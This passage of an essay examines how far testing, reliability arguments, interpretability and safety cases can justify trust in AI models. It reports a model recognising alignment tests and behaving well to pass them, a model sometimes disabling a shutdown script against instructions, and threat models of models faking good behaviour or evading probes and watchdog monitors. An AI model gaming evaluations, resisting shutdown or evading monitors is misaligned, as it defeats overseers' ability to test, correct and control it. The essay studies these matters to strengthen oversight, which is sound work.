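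Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. After a good cup from a reliable machine, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than it would be if an unreliable machine had made a good cup by luck. The person drinking it does not have to know how the machine works.

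In Goldman's version, the machine only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone has reason to think so. Durán and Formanek want scientists to give reasons for considering a simulation reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether quite different models give the same result. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5–10% more of the population affected.
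- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend this to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in trusting its doses if it is reliable, even though nobody can follow its workings. They also argue that explanation tools do not remove the need to trust an opaque system. If a second program produces a heat map to show why an algorithm classified a mole as cancerous, the doctor needs a reason to believe that program, which is also opaque.

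This objection is weaker than it looks, at least for a reliabilist. If researchers have tried an interpretability tool on many models with known flaws and it has usually found them, they have reason to rely on it without a further explanation of the tool, just as hospital staff have reason to rely on dose-AI. Durán and Jongsma themselves allow that transparency can contribute to a system's reliability. A reliabilist can therefore use evidence from inside a model if the methods for getting it have a good record of their own.

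Durán and Jongsma think an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its prediction, but the doctor still needs a moral justification for how they respond to it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both believe the algorithm and put safety first. Babic and colleagues think the main task is deciding how to act on a prediction.

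### Whether the mechanism is worth looking for

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that searching for a model's mechanisms is a poor use of researchers' time. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, developers could probably replace the model with a far smaller one. An incomplete explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

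Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's track record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that performed one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

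The track record is good evidence that researchers should distrust a simple explanation of a neuron until they have tried to disprove it. Since the article came out, however, Anthropic has audited Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model could recognise it was being tested without saying so, so interpretability research can no longer be said to have produced almost nothing useful. The compression argument is a strong objection to summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but most safety questions are narrower. For example, a lender's model either uses postcodes or doesn't, however large it is. Unusual cases are just as much of a problem for testers, who also see mostly ordinary ones.

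Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, not testing alone. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. This is still work on a model's internals, so their article supports giving up on finding detailed circuits much more than relying on behaviour alone.

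### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a developer runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

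When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 60 times without a certain complication may feel that it never happens, but the record is compatible with a rate of 5%. The same arithmetic applies to a model:

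| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

For many purposes, it is feasible to test a model enough. A hospital that wants to know whether a model misreads fewer than one scan in a thousand needs to test it on about 3,000 scans with no mistakes. The hospital can also tolerate some mistakes from the model if its radiologists make more.

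Rare catastrophes require far more testing. If a model passes n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. To be equally confident that the expected number of failures in use is at most one, the developer therefore needs about three times as many tests as there will be uses, all without a failure. A single failure during testing would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The tests also have to be independent. If a developer runs 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each, and the model's success depends entirely on the prompt, the three million runs count as only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in a thousand even if every run succeeds.

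A developer usually knows more about a model than its test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such background knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen the event, because standard ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates. For example, after 10,000 tests without a failure, a Bayesian who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 20,000, and the tests cannot show which starting point was better.

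The reliabilist can appeal to the record of earlier models. If ten similar models have each served millions of people without a certain kind of failure, it is reasonable to start with a low estimate of the chance that the eleventh will fail that way. But developers worry most about a new model when it can do things the earlier ones could not.

### When use differs from the tests

The bound also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. Suppose that a fraction q of real uses are of some kind that the testers left out, and that the model fails in a fraction r of those. Its overall failure rate is then

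(1 − q) × p + q × r

and the tests set a limit only on p. If one use in 1,000 is of the untested kind and the model fails in a tenth of these, it will fail at least once in 10,000 uses overall. That is 100 times the bound from three million clean tests, and another three million tests of the same kind would do nothing to reveal it.

Medicine has the same problem. Howick and colleagues recount that the drug benoxaprofen proved effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have reduced liver function, so knowing the mechanism could have warned doctors not to extend the result to them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also overextended a bad result, by applying the CAST trial's findings to many kinds of heart disease it did not study.

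A drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial, but a model with evaluation awareness might. Every real use could then be of the untested kind (q = 1), and the developer would have a tight bound only on how often the model fails on inputs it treats as tests.

### Watching the model in use

Reliabilists can reply that nobody should rely only on tests done before release. London wants regulators to restrict each medical AI system to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would look for circumstances in which the system becomes inaccurate and compare it with standard care in trials. Hospitals would keep auditing it as their patients and practices changed. Howick and colleagues suggest that doctors could introduce a promising treatment slowly and adjust it based on what they observe. Gradual introduction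 helps with the problem of unrepresentative tests because the evidence comes from real users.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft letters to patients, and the first 10,000 contain no serious errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3 in 10,000, so the hospital should be prepared for up to about 30 serious errors in the next 100,000 letters. If staff read the letters before they go out, they will catch most of these errors, and the hospital can pause the system if there are too many. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* makes a similar distinction, finding the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but not extending it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

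This approach only works if people notice the failures. Before CAST, doctors widely prescribed heart-rhythm drugs without having established whether the drugs were killing people. A doctor with 20 patients like those in the trial would expect 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and about 1.5 with them. One more death among people with damaged hearts would look like bad luck. The investigators could see the pattern because they had 1,455 patients, about half of them on placebo. An AI system that makes slightly worse decisions than the staff it replaced could likewise do harm for years unless someone compares its results with what would have happened without it.

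People also have to be able to recover from the failures. A hospital can learn from a bad letter, but waiting to learn from the first time a model helps someone cause a pandemic would be too dangerous. The early stages of a release also may not be representative of the later ones. A model that would misuse access to a power grid might have nothing to gain from misbehaving while it only drafts letters, so its good behavior at that stage is weak evidence of what it would do with the grid.

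The developer can respond by keeping the stakes low at every stage, for instance by limiting what the model can do without human approval, so that no single failure is a disaster. This is often practical for a model that reads scans or drafts letters, and good tests with competent monitoring may then be enough to justify trusting it. Keeping the stakes low is much harder when a model works faster than people can check and has access to the systems they use to check it.

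## The case for mechanism as one part of a safety case

Tests can miss rare or hidden failures, and nobody can yet explain a large language model well enough to do without tests. A developer might therefore use both tests and evidence from inside the model, and expect less of each. On this view, internal evidence can support the claim that a model is safe to release, but is not enough to establish it alone. Most of the support still comes from tests, monitoring and limits on the model's access. Internal evidence is worth having when it can settle a doubt that more testing would leave open.

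### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that researchers normally have to show two things to establish a causal claim in medicine: that the cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might explain the link, and that a mechanism connects them and can account for the correlation. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

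The main argument for using evidence about mechanisms is that correlations can arise in many ways. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) lists thirteen possible explanations of an observed correlation, and only one of them is that the first thing causes the second. For example, staff may also treat patients who get a drug differently in other ways, or two diseases may both become more common for unrelated reasons. Evidence about mechanisms helps researchers rule out such explanations because it indicates which way causation could run and which other factors a study needs to control for.

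Williamson gives the example of mobile phones. The largest study of phones and cancer found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, confirmed it. But when the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed the evidence, it found only weak support for any mechanism, so it considered chance or bias the most likely explanation. It did not rule out that phones cause cancer, but it did not regard this as established.

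The thesis requires researchers to show that a mechanism exists, but not to know its details, and clinical studies can themselves be evidence of a mechanism. The thesis still conflicts with the rankings of evidence that many doctors learn, which put clinical studies far above laboratory work. Williamson reproduces one ranking from a medical school tutorial that puts animal and test-tube research below opinions. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that evidence of mechanisms should complement evidence of correlation rather than rank below it.

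Smoking is the obvious counterexample. In 1962, before anyone had established how smoke causes cancer, Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, finds this counterexample plausible and considers a weaker thesis from the philosopher Donald Gillies, which requires only that a mechanism be plausible. Wilde thinks the weaker thesis makes it hard to maintain Russo and Williamson's view that a doctor who explains a patient's cancer by their smoking is pointing to a mechanism that really exists.

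That drawback matters more to philosophers of explanation than to someone deciding whether to release a model. The smoking case suggests that a correlation can be enough when researchers have dealt with the other explanations for it. When they have not, as in the phone case, a mechanism seems to matter a great deal. If a spam filter has a good test record, the obvious explanation is that it sorts spam well. But a model with evaluation awareness may have a good record because it recognises tests, and more tests of the same kind will not rule that out.

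Williamson also distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can be right when acting has few downsides or failing to act would do serious harm. Similarly, a developer may have good reason to hold back a model it suspects of sabotage long before it can establish that the suspicion is true.

Williamson argues that the thesis also accounts for extrapolation (applying a result to cases that nobody studied) better than evidence-based medicine does. In the benoxaprofen case, doctors who knew the mechanism could have foreseen that results from younger patients would not carry over to frail elderly ones. A developer who wants to extrapolate from tests to real use needs to know whether the same mechanism produces the good behaviour in both.

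### A perfect score from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, so the result did not show that it was well aligned.

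Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a simple way to separate the two explanations, which Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. They compared the model's activations on a prompt saying it was in a test with those on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user. The difference gave them a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern during the alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

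This is strong evidence that the 0% did not measure alignment, but much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some of the tests and behaved well because of it. Changing a model's activations can also disturb its behaviour in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by subtracting a random pattern of the same size and seeing whether the model misbehaves then too.

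Internal evidence supplemented testing here rather than replacing it. It showed that the tests were not measuring what Anthropic wanted to measure, and the researchers used it to partly repair them. They needed to show that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, but they did not need anything close to a full account of the model. Williamson similarly requires researchers to show that a mechanism exists, but not to know all its details.

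### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team concludes from this case that researchers should pick problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure whether their methods help. The team calls the real goal a North Star. An example is making future models believe that nobody is testing them. Since those models don't exist yet, researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Success on this task should be enough to convince them that they have moved towards the goal.

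The team learned the value of proxy tasks by spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the dictionary-building tools in Grosse's sketch. For months it made them better at reconstructing a model's activations without finding out whether this made them more useful. It learned far more once it tried using them for practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Simple probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

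Researchers can also fool themselves with a proxy task. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks it should lie. It might get a perfect score on a benchmark of such lies and still miss strategic deception.

Researchers who take the pragmatic approach don't study a model's internals when a simpler method works. In one experiment, DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

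That is a causal explanation supported by an experiment, and it required no knowledge of the network. But it depended on a chain of thought that revealed the problem, and researchers may not have one with newer models.

Nanda does not expect interpretability to make AI safe by itself. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that developers need "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence. He thinks interpretability researchers could be especially useful when a model has done something alarming, such as putting a security hole in code for monitoring AI. The developer must then find out whether the model was malicious or confused, and may not respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened.

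Some people think this approach gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that when researchers have to compete on measurable tasks against methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that wins survives, whether or not it produced any understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and want some of the field to keep doing it, but they expect too many researchers to choose it because it appeals to them more.

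The pragmatic approach is clearly better for a developer writing a safety case this year, who needs methods that already work on the model in question. The objection is stronger over the longer term. If a safety case must eventually show that a model has no hidden way to cause a disaster, someone will have to develop a much fuller account of models than a good probe provides.

### Where internal evidence enters the argument

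Engineers of hospital systems and other safety-critical software had considered how to use explanations in safety cases well before AI companies took an interest. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, studied a system that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. Engineers normally check software against a list of requirements, but nobody can write down everything such a system should do for every patient. Explanations give clinicians another way to check the system, by showing whether its predictions depend on sensible medical factors. The researchers conclude that explanations are valuable evidence in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety. They treat explainability as one of six things that matter, along with performance, data management, robustness, the way people interact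 with the system, and other safety controls.

Calling a model interpretable does not specify what anyone can do with the interpretation. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) offer a standard argument for interpretability that developers fill in for their own system. Under Ward's guidance for engineers, *Interpretability requirements*, a developer has to decide what needs explaining, when, and to whom. An accident investigator needs to know why the system made a particular decision. A developer trying to predict failures needs to understand the model's overall logic, and a patient could probably use neither explanation. A safety case that shows a model is interpretable to its developers therefore does not show that it is interpretable to its users.

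*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for the safety of the most capable models. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Internal evidence could matter most for the third kind, which they call a trustworthiness argument.

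Suppose a developer has a model do its work while several other models, the watchdogs, check what it does. One trustworthiness argument for this arrangement has four steps:

1. If only one of the models misbehaves, the others will catch it, so isolated failures are unlikely to be catastrophic.
2. If real use is not too different from the tests, the developer can list the reasons why all the models might fail together.
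3. Most of these reasons are unlikely to apply. For example, the developer can train the watchdogs on different data so that they don't make the same mistakes, and can lock out users who keep trying to jailbreak them.
4. The remaining reason is that the models are faking good behaviour until they have a chance to do harm together, and the developer shows that they are not.

Interpretability belongs in the fourth step. Researchers might find the internal pattern that represents a model's belief that it could get away with misbehaving, and strengthen it. If the model then misbehaved, its earlier good behavior was probably faked. This task is narrower than certifying the whole model, because researchers are looking for one kind of reasoning rather than every input that could make the model fail. But the argument still fails if the first three steps are wrong, even if the fourth is sound.

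Clymer and colleagues rated such arguments on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could provide at best, and whether they would still apply to very powerful AI:

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability shows that the model is not faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model cannot fake good behaviour without revealing it in its written reasoning | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
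| A formal proof shows that the model has a safety property | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Developers can predict the behaviour of specially trained test models | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

These are informed judgements from March 2024, and the second row already looks too favourable for the newest models. That makes the first row's weak practicality a bigger problem.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, think that safety cases of this kind start too late. They say AI researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because the developer looked for problems and found none. Engineers test whether an aircraft engine can withstand bird strikes, but its safety depends on decisions they made throughout its design. A proper safety case starts when development starts and continues until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that confirms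 what a company had already decided to do.

This criticism is fair, although engine designers have an advantage over AI developers. They choose each part for reasons they understand, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, and rely on late tests partly because they have little else to rely on. Internal evidence could help if developers collected it earlier. Ward suggests using interpretability to find gaps in the training data, choose between models, trace flaws to their causes and, later, investigate accidents, but very little of this can be done in an audit the week before release.

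### What the evidence would have to show

Suppose a developer wants a model to edit the code of the servers it runs on. As part of the safety case, the developer offers a probe that reads the model's activations and is meant to raise an alarm when the model intends to plant a hidden flaw. The probe has not raised an alarm for months. The developer would have to meet seven conditions before anyone should find this reassuring, and each rules out a different way the model could do harm without setting off the probe.

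The claim has to be about a precise property. "The model is aligned" is too vague, because people could dispute whether almost any behaviour contradicted it. "The model does not knowingly write code that gives access to an unauthorised person" is much better. The word "knowingly" also makes clear that the claim excludes security holes the model creates by accident. A probe for bad intentions would not detect those, so the developer still needs ordinary code review.

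The account of what the probe measures must also be faithful to the model. A probe trained on examples of sabotage might instead detect discussions of computer security. It would then do well on the examples but fail when the model planted a flaw in date-formatting code. Convincing interpretations have turned out to be wrong before, as with the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning did not hold for new sentences.

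The probe also has to cover every route to a hidden flaw, which Grosse's sketch could not guarantee for its features. If the developer can't show this, it has to say which routes are open and what else would block them, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to the login system.

The developer needs to know how often the probe detects sabotage, and testing it on easy examples will overstate that rate. Clymer and colleagues describe a harder, blind test. Evaluators train two models, one of which misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs, and ask the developer to work out which it is. The developer sees the models only on inputs where both behave well, so their outputs don't reveal the answer. The detection rate over many such tests would help estimate how often the probe catches real sabotage, provided that the planted flaws resemble those that arise on their own.

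The developer should not have trained the model against the probe. If the developer penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, training might remove the bad intention, or it might teach the model to represent the intention in a way that the probe misses. The alarms would stop in both cases, so their absence would no longer help to tell the two apart. This condition is in some tension with the advice to use internal evidence throughout development. A reasonable compromise is to use findings to choose training data but keep some measurements out of training altogether. Training a separate copy of the model to evade the probe, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, is also fine because it shows how easily a model could do so.

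The evidence has to apply to the version the developer releases, in the setting where people will use it. Developers often keep training a model after the first audits, then give it new instructions and tools. Any of these changes could alter the patterns the probe relies on. The months of silence also mean little if the model had no access to the servers during that time and so had nothing to sabotage.

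Finally, the safety case has to compare the result with a limit on risk set beforehand, or the developer will be tempted to accept whatever risk the result implies. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment. Suppose the developer thinks the chance would be 2% without the probe. The probe then has to reduce the risk to a twentieth, so it can miss at most 5% of attempts, provided staff stop every attempt it catches. To show this with 95% confidence, the probe would have to succeed in about 60 independent blind tests without a miss, since 3/60 = 0.05. A probe that detected 80% of attempts would leave a risk of 0.4%, four times the limit. The 2% is the least certain number here, and work on the probe cannot justify it.

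These conditions are demanding because the developer wants to be reassured when the probe doesn't go off. Acting on an alarm requires much less evidence. If the probe goes off and investigators find a hidden flaw in the code, the developer should take the model off the servers, even if nobody knows the probe's detection rate or whether it covers every route. Current methods can therefore be very useful for finding problems but give little reason to think there are none.

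### A guarantee from a mechanism

Researchers have turned a mechanistic explanation into a proof in one very simple setting. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

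There are only 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run a network on all of them and count the mistakes. This proves its accuracy, but the proof is very long, and the method becomes impossible for larger networks. They wanted to find out whether knowing how the network works would allow a shorter proof.

The mechanism is simple. The network uses attention, a step that decides how much weight each item in the input gets. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number one smaller, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 10, 48, 49 and 50, about 73% of the weight goes to 50, so the network answers 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed the part of attention that depends on position.

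Knowing this, the researchers could skip most of the inputs. For example, they proved that the network must get the input 12, 30, 50, 7 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7. The simpler inputs have the same largest number and the same last number, and only one other number. There are far fewer of these, so the proof is much shorter. Other proofs used more of the mechanism to avoid checking even these one by one. In total, the researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and they also tested the approach on 604 more networks that read lists of other lengths.

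The shorter proofs guarantee less:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining two parts of the network more precisely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a short proof leaves out details, and the guarantee has to hold even if those details have the worst possible effect. Some of the short proofs guaranteed only an accuracy close to zero.

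This pessimism is the method's main attraction. The researcher with the probe has to argue separately that the explanation is faithful and covers every route to the failure. In a compact proof, a poor explanation produces a weak guarantee and can't produce false reassurance. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared proofs of the same type across their networks. The proofs could guarantee higher accuracy for networks that a simplified account of the attention step fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source.

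The same pessimism makes the method hard to extend. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which could be off by 1% in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the result will typically be off by about 10%. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7, an error of 170%. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer network. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, in which case understanding the network better would not help. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would lack the certainty of a proof.

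Later work has applied the method to other tasks, but not to anything like a commercial model. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two further papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues' networks are also tiny, and learn to multiply the elements of a finite group, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The networks in the original experiment have about 8,300 adjustable numbers, while Chinchilla, the language model whose circuits a DeepMind team spent months studying, has about eight million times as many.

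Even the 95.3% guarantee would be of little use against rare disasters, because it allows mistakes on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the average network makes only about 13,000. Someone who only wanted to know the network's average accuracy could test 10,000 random inputs and be 95% confident that it was above 99%. A proof is worth the extra work when someone needs to be certain about every input, including those no tester would think of.

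For that, they also need an exact statement to prove. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is exact, but nobody has written a formula for "the model does not plant a hidden flaw". Clymer and colleagues knew of no formal property whose proof would be a complete argument for trusting a model. Better automated provers could make proofs much easier to find, but people would still have to decide what to prove and check that the proof's assumptions hold in the real world.

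## The case that causes are not reasons

A proof that a network always picks the largest of four numbers is useful only to someone who wants the largest number. People disagree much more about what a model should do when it allocates kidneys or predicts deaths, and even a complete account of how the model works would not settle that disagreement. Several philosophers and legal scholars therefore think the search for mechanisms has distracted people from the more important task of giving reasons why a model's decisions are acceptable.

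### Why John gave blood

Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which favour the act. In their example, a man named John suspects he has a blood-borne disease but can't be bothered to see his doctor. He donates blood instead, knowing that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to learn the result explains why he donates but does not justify it, because a doctor's test would tell him just as much without putting patients at risk.

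The same consideration can be a reason of both kinds. If John had donated because patients needed blood, their need would have motivated him and also counted in favour of donating. But finding out what motivated him requires learning something about John, while finding out whether he should have donated mostly requires thinking about patients and infections.

American appeal courts often work with normative reasons. They generally ask whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. They don't investigate whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor was really moved by sympathy for the police. Babic and colleagues want people to review AI decisions in much the same way. A model has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the closest thing it has to motivating reasons is the cause of its output, which is what a mechanistic explanation describes. Babic and colleagues compare asking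 for a model's reasons to a parent asking a child why they threw a rock at a window. The parent does not want to hear how the child bent down and picked up the rock.

### Kidneys and sports cars

Babic and colleagues build their argument on two cases in which an explanation of the network doesn't answer the main question. In the first, the hospital model predicts when patients will die, and the question is whether telling them respects their dignity and autonomy. In the second, a model decides who gets scarce donor organs, and the question is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable.

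They also argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People sensibly trust drugs that nobody fully understands, such as paracetamol, so understanding isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because people who understood the transparent organ-allocation method that marks down drivers of red sports cars would trust it less.

The sports car example works, but it also shows why looking inside is useful. A patient who could not see the rule would have kept trusting a method that did not deserve it. Babic and colleagues concede in a note that understanding can be enough to justify distrust. This concession is much more important than its placement suggests, because a hospital choosing a model needs to know when not to trust it.

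Most of their criticism of explanations concerns tools such as LIME, which does not examine the network's internals. If a model refuses Steve a loan, LIME fits a simple formula that gives roughly the same answers as the model for applicants like Steve, and presents the formula as the explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different formula, because such a simple formula can match the model closely for similar applicants but not for everyone. At the panel described by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Babic compared such tools to a court clerk who reports that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

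This is a serious problem for LIME, but much less of one for a circuit that researchers have confirmed by changing it and watching the output change. Babic and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mechanistic explanations in general are unnecessary for ethical decisions and not even desirable. The mortality case supports the claim that they are unnecessary for at least some decisions, but it gives no reason to think that a true explanation would be undesirable.

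### What Tom should hear

Suppose an automated system puts a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney, and he asks why. Babic and colleagues would compare the patients by how badly they need a kidney, how likely their transplants are to succeed, and how many years of good health they would gain. They might also hold that race, ethnicity and religion must never affect the decision, whatever the consequences. On their account, a model is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. The justification may appeal to the outcomes, the process or both.

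On this view, people should reason about which moral principle takes priority, because the facts a model learns from cannot determine that. A model might learn what most people approve of, but majorities have approved of terrible things, including slavery.

Babic and colleagues do not think every decision needs a justification. Demanding one for each trade an algorithm makes on a stock exchange would be silly, but a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions in between, they suggest giving a justification only to people who apply for it. Having to justify a decision exposes it to challenge and makes people stop and think. It can also show respect for someone who will not get what they need. Babic and colleagues admit that a justification can serve merely to placate people, but they consider that a bad reason for giving one.

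They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. The model must be reliable as well as justifiable, so a good moral argument for a hospital's policy would not be grounds for trusting a model that carries out that policy badly.

### Why are these the rules?

People who want a model explained usually hope to use the explanation to judge the model. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) finds that they mostly rely on intuition to get from the explanation to the judgement. The paper distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can make sense of even when they can inspect them, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow without being able to tell why such rules would work.

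Intuition works well when a rule is obviously wrong. Doctors could see at once that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. In another well-known case, researchers found that a model distinguished wolves from huskies largely by whether there was snow in the picture. Snow is plainly not part of a wolf, and it is easy to explain the mistake by saying that photographers more often find wolves in the snow. But Selbst and Barocas report that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

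Intuition is much less useful when a rule is merely strange. One study found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer. An analyst at the company involved thought that installing a browser showed that someone was an informed consumer who makes active choices. That might be true, or it might just be a plausible story. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would make it illegal to use such a pattern if nobody can explain it and it disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas reply that a pattern can be valid even if nobody has thought of the reason for it, and that finding such patterns is much of the point of machine learning.

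They recommend that developers document how they made the model. To judge whether its rules are justified, people need to know what values and constraints shaped the problem the developers set out to solve, how these influenced the model, and how staff use its output to make the final decision. The network contains little of this information. For example, researchers could trace every neuron that responds to web browsers without finding out whether the employer wanted loyal staff or merely cheap recruitment.

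### A camera at the stadium gate

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, say more about what developers should disclose. By design publicity they mean giving the public the information it needs to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. They work through the example of a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep terrorists out, and ask for four kinds of information:

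- The system's goals and why they are worth pursuing. The stadium wants to prevent an attack, but also to treat people fairly and avoid turning away too many fans.
- How the developers turned these goals into something a computer can measure. They might count letting in a terrorist and turning away a fan as equally bad, and define fairness as equal error rates across races and genders.
- How well the system achieves its goals, and how the developers tested this. It may work better on men, for example, or only in good light.
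- Proof that the stadium applies the same rule to everyone.

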